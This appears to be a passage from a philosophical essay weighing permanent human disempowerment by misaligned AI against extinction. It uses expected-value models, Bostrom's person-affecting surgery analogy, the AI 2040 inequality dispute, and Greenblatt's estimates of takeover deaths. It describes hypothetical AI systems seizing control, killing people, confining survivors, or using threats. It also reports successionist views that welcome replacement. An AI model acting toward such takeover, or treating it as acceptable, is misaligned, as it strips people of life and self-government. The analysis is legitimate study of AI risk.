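Moorhouse and MacAskill treat a future's value as the product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to explain how one flaw could ruin it. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth only about 3% of the maximum. The size of the human share could be another factor. If value is proportional to that share, a share of a billionth makes the product tiny even if people are perfectly happy and free, but it makes almost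 no difference if value levels off early. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result, although some futures could easily be worse than nothing.

Someone unsure which of the three rules is right could average them. With equal weights, a billionth would be worth about 52% of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill think averages like this are arbitrary, because averaging this way requires the best future to beat extinction by the same amount on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging this way would have had to cut the weight of the linear view by a similar factor, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest giving more weight to views without an upper limit, so 52% is probably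 too high.

Even on the linear rule, a tiny percentage doesn't mean a bleak life. A commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one must be barren or hollow. The percentage only compares that future with the best one, and the people in the four galaxies might never notice what they are missing.

### A share by right or at the AI systems' pleasure

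It also matters whether people can count on keeping what they have. In Nesov's scenario, humans keep their galaxies for as long as the AI systems care slightly about them. Nesov expects this care to last indefinitely if the systems can stop their own values from drifting. On Sparrow's view, people who depended on it would be no freer with four galaxies than with one planet.

Suppose people could choose between four galaxies that nobody can take away and 400 that the AI systems have a 50% chance of taking back almost immediately. On the linear rule, the 400 are worth fifty times as much. On the logarithmic rule, the four secure galaxies are worth 56% of the maximum and the 400 insecure ones only 33%. If value levels off early, the four are worth about 100% and the 400 about 50%. Anyone who thinks a small share is enough therefore has a strong reason to care how secure it is.

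Property rights might give humans some security. Millidge suggests that AI systems doing business with one another may keep the existing rules of ownership because everyone already knows them. A small human share might be safer than a large one, since the AI systems would gain little by taking it. He accepts that intense competition could slowly displace humans anyway, and that a single dominant AI would have no reason to give them anything unless it was aligned.

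*On Owning Galaxies* dismisses the idea that people will soon trade shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to "a huge lack of imagination". A reply grants that ownership may not survive but defends its survival as one scenario worth considering. It argues that AI systems might keep following their companies' written specifications, as they do now, instead of redistributing wealth according to their own idea of what is good.

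Somebody would also have to enforce ownership over enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a suggestion that every probe sent to settle space should meet a condition that protects property rights, and proposes superintelligent surveillance to enforce it. If the AI rulers controlled that surveillance, people would be as dependent on them as before. People would hold their galaxies by right only if they controlled the surveillance themselves, or if it were bound by a law that the rulers couldn't change.

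### What becomes of everything else

On the linear rule, the size of the human share hardly affects how good the whole future is. Let *s* be the human share and *q* the value AI systems get from the rest, compared with what humans would have achieved with it. The future is then worth

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

If *s* is a billionth, this is nearly equal to *q*, so the verdict depends almost entirely on what the AI systems do. Giving humans a thousand times more would change the result by less than a millionth.

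Nesov does not count sufficiently alien AI systems as part of humanity's future unless humanity would endorse them on reflection. To someone who cares only about that future, even a galaxy full of happy AI minds could have no value.

If value levels off early, the four human galaxies already provide nearly all the possible value, so the AI systems can add very little. They can still do a great deal of harm, because a limit on how good the future can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be.

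### The dispute over *AI 2040*

Humans could also keep the rest of the resources themselves but divide them very unequally. This possibility caused a dispute in 2026 over *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the alternative is an intelligence explosion that either ends the world or dooms it to "permanent techno-oligarchy".

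*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to how the scenario ends. Everyone receives a claim on resources in space and may sell it, so people who were rich before superintelligence buy up other people's galaxies. The rest become a permanent underclass, though a rich one by the standards of 2026. The post places this future between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well things might go, but holds that no one should treat the inequality as acceptable.

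The main argument that keeping a small share would still be a catastrophe is that more resources would allow longer lives, not just more luxury. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running for about a thousand times as long. This argument treats the value of a single life as proportional to its length. Readers who think a trillion years is already long enough will find it much less persuasive.

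The other arguments don't depend on how value grows. If people expect their wealth when superintelligence arrives to fix their position permanently, they have a reason to take reckless bets beforehand and to fight any safety measure that delays a payout. Another concern is that politicians would remember only the claim that a permanent underclass is fine, and drop the condition that everyone must be rich.

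*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes two remedies. The first is to ban people from selling their share, much as the law bans them from selling their organs. The author compares free sale to the privatisation of Russian industry, in which citizens sold their vouchers cheaply and a few people ended up in control. The second is to allocate only the nearest thousand light years now and each further shell later, so that no single decade settles everything. A commenter warns that people could win the later rounds by copying themselves, and the author suggests treating all the copies as one person.

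A ban on sales could waste resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if everyone got an equal share and could hardly trade, many resources might go to people who had no use for them. On the linear rule, every idle galaxy is a serious loss. According to the post, though, nearly everyone would probably find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home.

One of the scenario's authors told readers that people should mostly hand such questions over to AI by this stage. AI Futures Project had described a specific settlement because it wanted a concrete picture of what the answers might look like. The author conceded that making AI systems competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

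Anyone who accepts the ending of *AI 2040* because even its poorest people are rich has accepted part of the case for Nesov's scenario. But the amounts are very different. Four billion galaxies divided equally among eight billion people come to half a galaxy each, or about 50 billion stars, compared with 50 stars each if humanity keeps a billionth. The poorest people in *AI 2040* would also live in a civilisation that humans still direct and could have made fairer. In Nesov's scenario, the AI systems would decide whether the division changed.

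## How bad permanent disempowerment is compared with extinction

Anyone who thinks four galaxies are practically worthless will probably think that permanent disempowerment is about as bad as extinction. Other writers rank the two very differently:

- About as bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned superintelligence creates a nearly worthless future but conserves humans "as we have done with giant pandas". Carlsmith gave a similar claim a 95% probability.
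- Far less bad. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence considers only people alive today, and by that standard a takeover they survive is much better than one that kills them.
- Not necessarily bad at all. Greaves allows for this, provided that the AI systems that replace humans are intelligent and sentient. Some people would go further and welcome the replacement. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls them AI successionists.
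- Possibly worse. Greenblatt points out that survivors could suffer fates as bad as death or worse, for instance if an AI hurt them to carry out a threat.

This disagreement is partly about what AI rulers would be like. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes rulers that create almost nothing of value, Greaves describes rulers that can have good lives, and Greenblatt's example involves cruel ones. Bostrom's paper differs from the others in whose lives it counts.

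### Extinction by AI and extinction by asteroid

People often compare disempowerment with extinction without specifying what causes the extinction, and the answer can depend on the cause. Suppose a future run by humans would be worth 100. Let A be the value of whatever an AI civilisation creates for itself, and H the value of the lives that humans live under its rule. The outcomes are then worth:

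- 0 if an asteroid kills everyone before anyone builds powerful AI
- A if AI kills everyone
- A + H if AI rules over surviving humans

If the AI civilisation would exist either way, its value cancels out, and living under AI rule is exactly H better than being killed by AI. Living under AI rule is A + H better than the asteroid, because everything the AI systems create also counts.

If A is 30 and H is 0.001, AI rule is far better than extinction by asteroid but only 0.001 better than extinction by AI. If A is −10, perhaps because the AI systems run huge numbers of miserable minds, extinction by asteroid is better than both AI outcomes. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems that picked up odd preferences about humans in training could produce universes that are somewhat net negative, though probably far from the worst possible.

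The hope that AI systems will flourish is therefore a reason to prefer an AI takeover to extinction by asteroid, but not to prefer AI rule to extinction by AI, because the systems could flourish just as well after killing everyone. Likewise, someone who argues that AI systems would waste the universe has a reason to consider a takeover about as bad as an asteroid, but still has to decide how much the survivors' lives matter.

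Greaves's benchmark, immediate and painless extinction, is much closer to the asteroid. By that benchmark, even an AI takeover that killed everyone might not count as an existential catastrophe. If A were 60, the loss would be 40, below her lower threshold of 50%.

The value of the AI civilisation cancels out only if the same kind of AI is in charge in both cases. In practice, an AI that spares people probably differs in other ways from one that kills them. Suppose half of the systems that might take over care a little about others, so they spare humans and create a future worth 10, while the other half kill everyone and create nothing of value. People who found themselves alive after a takeover could raise their estimate of the future's value from 5 to 10. But nearly all of that increase would come from learning which kind of AI had taken over, because the decision to spare them would itself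 have added only H.

### Why survivors might hardly count

On the total view, permanent disempowerment could be nearly as bad as extinction. If value is linear in resources and doesn't level off early, H is tiny compared with what humans could have achieved across the accessible universe. For a population of a billion on Earth over a billion years, it is at most about one part in 10¹⁶. If the AI systems create nothing of value, comfortable disempowerment therefore loses all but that fraction of what extinction would lose.

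Roughly a hundred billion people have lived so far. If they averaged forty years each, the survivors would still live about 250,000 times as many years as all of them combined. Permanent disempowerment is therefore "about as bad" as extinction only in the sense that the two losses are almost equal as shares of the whole. The difference between them is larger than any loss people have ever suffered.

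A chance of recovery would add far more to this sum than the survivors' lives would. Even a one-in-a-million chance of regaining the whole future would be worth ten billion times H. Someone who holds the total view should therefore care much more about whether survivors could ever regain power than about how comfortably they live.

By the same arithmetic, survival can be slightly worse than extinction. Suppose preserving the Earth took a billionth of the AI systems' resources, roughly the most Greenblatt expects, and the systems used the universe as well as humans would have. Sparing people would then lose ten million times as much value as their lives added. A commenter on Greenblatt's post estimates that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could instead be used to perform about 10³⁹ computer operations. That is enough for some 300 trillion years of digital life,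 using Bostrom's 2003 figure for the human brain's computing power.

Another commenter says this reasoning would lead them to prefer a universe without biological humans, and calls the conclusion "kind of heretical". Greenblatt replies by asking whether humans who met aliens would do something as bad as killing them to turn their planet into computers. He thinks AI systems might plausibly respect what existing beings want. Most people would agree that eight billion people have a claim not to be killed, even if someone else could make better use of their atoms, but the total view gives that claim no separate weight.

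### What people keep if they survive

If an AI killed all eight billion people tomorrow, and they had forty years left on average, they would lose 320 billion years of life. Under comfortable AI rule, they might lose none of those years. They would also keep their families and friends, and could go on having children.

Human culture would continue too. Greaves mentions work by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler and others on how extinction might be enormously bad for reasons other than lost well-being. If one of those reasons is that languages, religions and music would end, comfortable disempowerment would avoid much of the harm. But some traditions are about self-rule, and a parliament whose votes decide nothing would only partly continue what earlier parliaments did. AI systems might also come to dominate culture, leaving human traditions mainly as hobbies.

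Killing people is also a different kind of wrong from taking their power. Someone who seizes a family's farm and lets them stay on as tenants has wronged them, but most people would think it much worse to shoot them. This difference doesn't depend on the size of the universe. In practice, however, the comparison is rarely between killing everyone and killing nobody, since Greenblatt expects a misaligned takeover to kill about half of all people on average. Disempowerment can also involve the greater wrong, because AI systems that rule people against their will may wrong everyone alive, while an asteroid that causes extinction wrongs nobody.

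A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a case in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until they die. The case separates the loss of a future from the killing, since humanity goes extinct in little more than a century without anyone being killed. The commenter is very confident that practically any elected politician would call this extremely catastrophic. If so, people object to extinction partly because nobody comes afterwards, and comfortable disempowerment avoids that as well as the killing. On a strict person-affecting view, though, universal infertility mainly harms people who wanted children or cared about what came after them. Someone with no such wishes might prefer it to living under AI rule.

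### Bostrom's argument from people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will probably follow within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, and x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

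(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A later model includes the possibility that waiting makes the launch safer. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch date about nine years away, when the risk is still 32%.

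Bostrom's 97% limit is the highest tolerable probability of extinction. He adds that the limit for misaligned superintelligence could be higher, plausibly 100%, because it is far from certain that everyone would die, and he cites Greenblatt's notes among other sources. If half of all people died and the rest lived the full 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 700 years. Judged by average life expectancy, even guaranteed disempowerment would be much better than carrying on as now.

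That result depends on AI rulers sharing their medicine. If survivors lived no longer than people do today, average life expectancy would fall from 40 years to 20. For the average to stay at 40, survivors would need about 80 more years each. An AI that cared slightly about people might well share the medicine, since doing so would take very few of its resources. However, Bostrom's models have no separate outcome for people who survive under misaligned AI.

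The model could represent the loss of self-government as a lower quality of life. If a year under AI rule were worth half as much as a year now, the 700 years would count as 350, still far more than 40. The result would reverse only if a year under AI rule were worth less than about 6% of a year now. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People who value life that highly when they are ill might also value it highly under AI rule, although losing freedom is quite different from losing health.

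According to a footnote, the probability of doom can be read as the expected share of people who die. A 50% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of half the population. These outcomes are very different for anyone who cares about later generations, because the surviving half, if free, could rebuild and still have almost the whole future ahead of them.

Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and most of what living people want apart from their own well-being. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

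A commenter on the forum version compares the paper's stance to that of someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care whether they kill others in the process, and adds that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. Another commenter replies that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and quotes a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

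Bostrom replies in the comments that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. According to the paper, its analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's explicit restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause".

The objection about what people want matters most for disempowerment. Someone who wants to help decide humanity's future loses something under AI rule, even if they live happily for 1,400 years. A model of how long and how well people live leaves out this loss unless the frustrated wish makes their life feel worse. A person-affecting view could count the loss, so the omission is a weakness of this model, not of person-affecting views in general.

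### Three outcomes on three views

The table compares each outcome with a good future that humans control. It assumes that the AI systems create nothing of value for themselves.

| Outcome | Total view | Person-affecting view | View that prizes self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | Total loss | Everyone loses the rest of their life | Self-government ends, and nobody is left to regain it |
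| Confinement | Almost total loss, or slightly worse than extinction | Anything from a serious loss to a fate worse than death | No self-government and little private freedom |
| Comfortable disempowerment | Almost total loss | Fairly small loss, and possibly better than life today | No self-government but a good deal of private freedom |

On the total view, extinction loses all 100 points, and comfortable disempowerment saves only the tiny amount H. Confinement saves a similar or smaller amount if the captives' lives are worth living. If their lives are so bad that H is negative, confinement is slightly worse than extinction. It could be much worse on views that strongly prioritise reducing suffering. If the AI systems created something valuable, all three outcomes would improve by about the same amount and stay in roughly the same order.

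On a person-affecting view, extinction deprives people of their remaining decades, or of many centuries if a good future would have brought much longer lives. Confinement varies most, from dull but decent captivity, which may be far better than death, to torture, which may be far worse. Medicine that keeps prisoners alive for 1,400 years would widen this range at both ends. In comfortable disempowerment, people mainly lose their say in the future and whatever their rulers withhold, but they might still live longer and better than anyone does now.

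For someone who cares about self-government, whether extinction is worse than permanent disempowerment depends on what exactly they value. If they want people to govern themselves, extinction is the worst outcome, because it also removes any chance of recovery. If they mainly object to people living under a master, endless AI rule might seem worse, because extinction leaves nobody to dominate. Comfortable disempowerment still leaves people without the power to make decisions together, but confinement is worse on either view, because captives can't even decide where to live or how to spend the day.

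Many people have risked death to free themselves from foreign rule or slavery, but this is weak evidence that people would prefer extinction to AI rule. Those who took the risk usually hoped that they would win, or at least that others would live in freedom after them, whereas extinction would leave nobody to be free.

### When the ranking would change a decision

Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreement about how many people a misaligned AI takeover would kill probably shouldn't much change what people do, since any survivors would be powerless. On typical worldviews, it makes little difference whether someone expects a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or gives it a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. Work to prevent misaligned takeovers would help avoid both extinction and the disempowerment of survivors.

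This seems right for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover. It is less convincing on a person-affecting view, where the difference between 25% and 90% is more than five billion lives. Greenblatt also notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run. How much effort those measures deserve depends heavily on how bad death is compared with living on without power.

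The ranking matters most when people have to trade a risk of takeover against a risk of extinction from another cause. Suppose faster AI development would lower the risk of a pandemic that kills everyone by 2 percentage points, because AI would help to design vaccines, but would raise the risk of comfortable disempowerment by 5 points. If extinction by pandemic has a badness of 1 and disempowerment has a badness of d, faster development is worth the risk only if

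5 × d < 2,

which means that d must be below 0.4.

Someone who thinks disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction should reject this trade, but someone who cares only about how long and how well people now alive will live should probably accept it. The value of what AI systems create also matters here, because the pandemic would leave no AI civilisation behind. On the total view, the trade is worth making if AI systems would achieve 70% of the value humans would have, since d is then about 0.3, but it is terrible if they would fill the universe with suffering, which puts d above 1.

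Deciding whether to resist AI rulers requires the other comparison. Suppose an AI that controls most of the world offers people a comfortable reserve to live in permanently. They could fight instead, with a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance that the AI kills everyone. The AI civilisation exists if people surrender, and also if they fight and lose, so surrender is worth A + H and fighting is worth 10 + 0.9 × A. On the total view, people should fight unless the AI civilisation would be about as good as a human one. On a person-affecting view, they should almost certainly surrender, because fighting would probably kill eight billion people who could otherwise live well. But if surrender left them with a better than 10% chance of regaining the whole future later, surrender would usually be better on the total view too.
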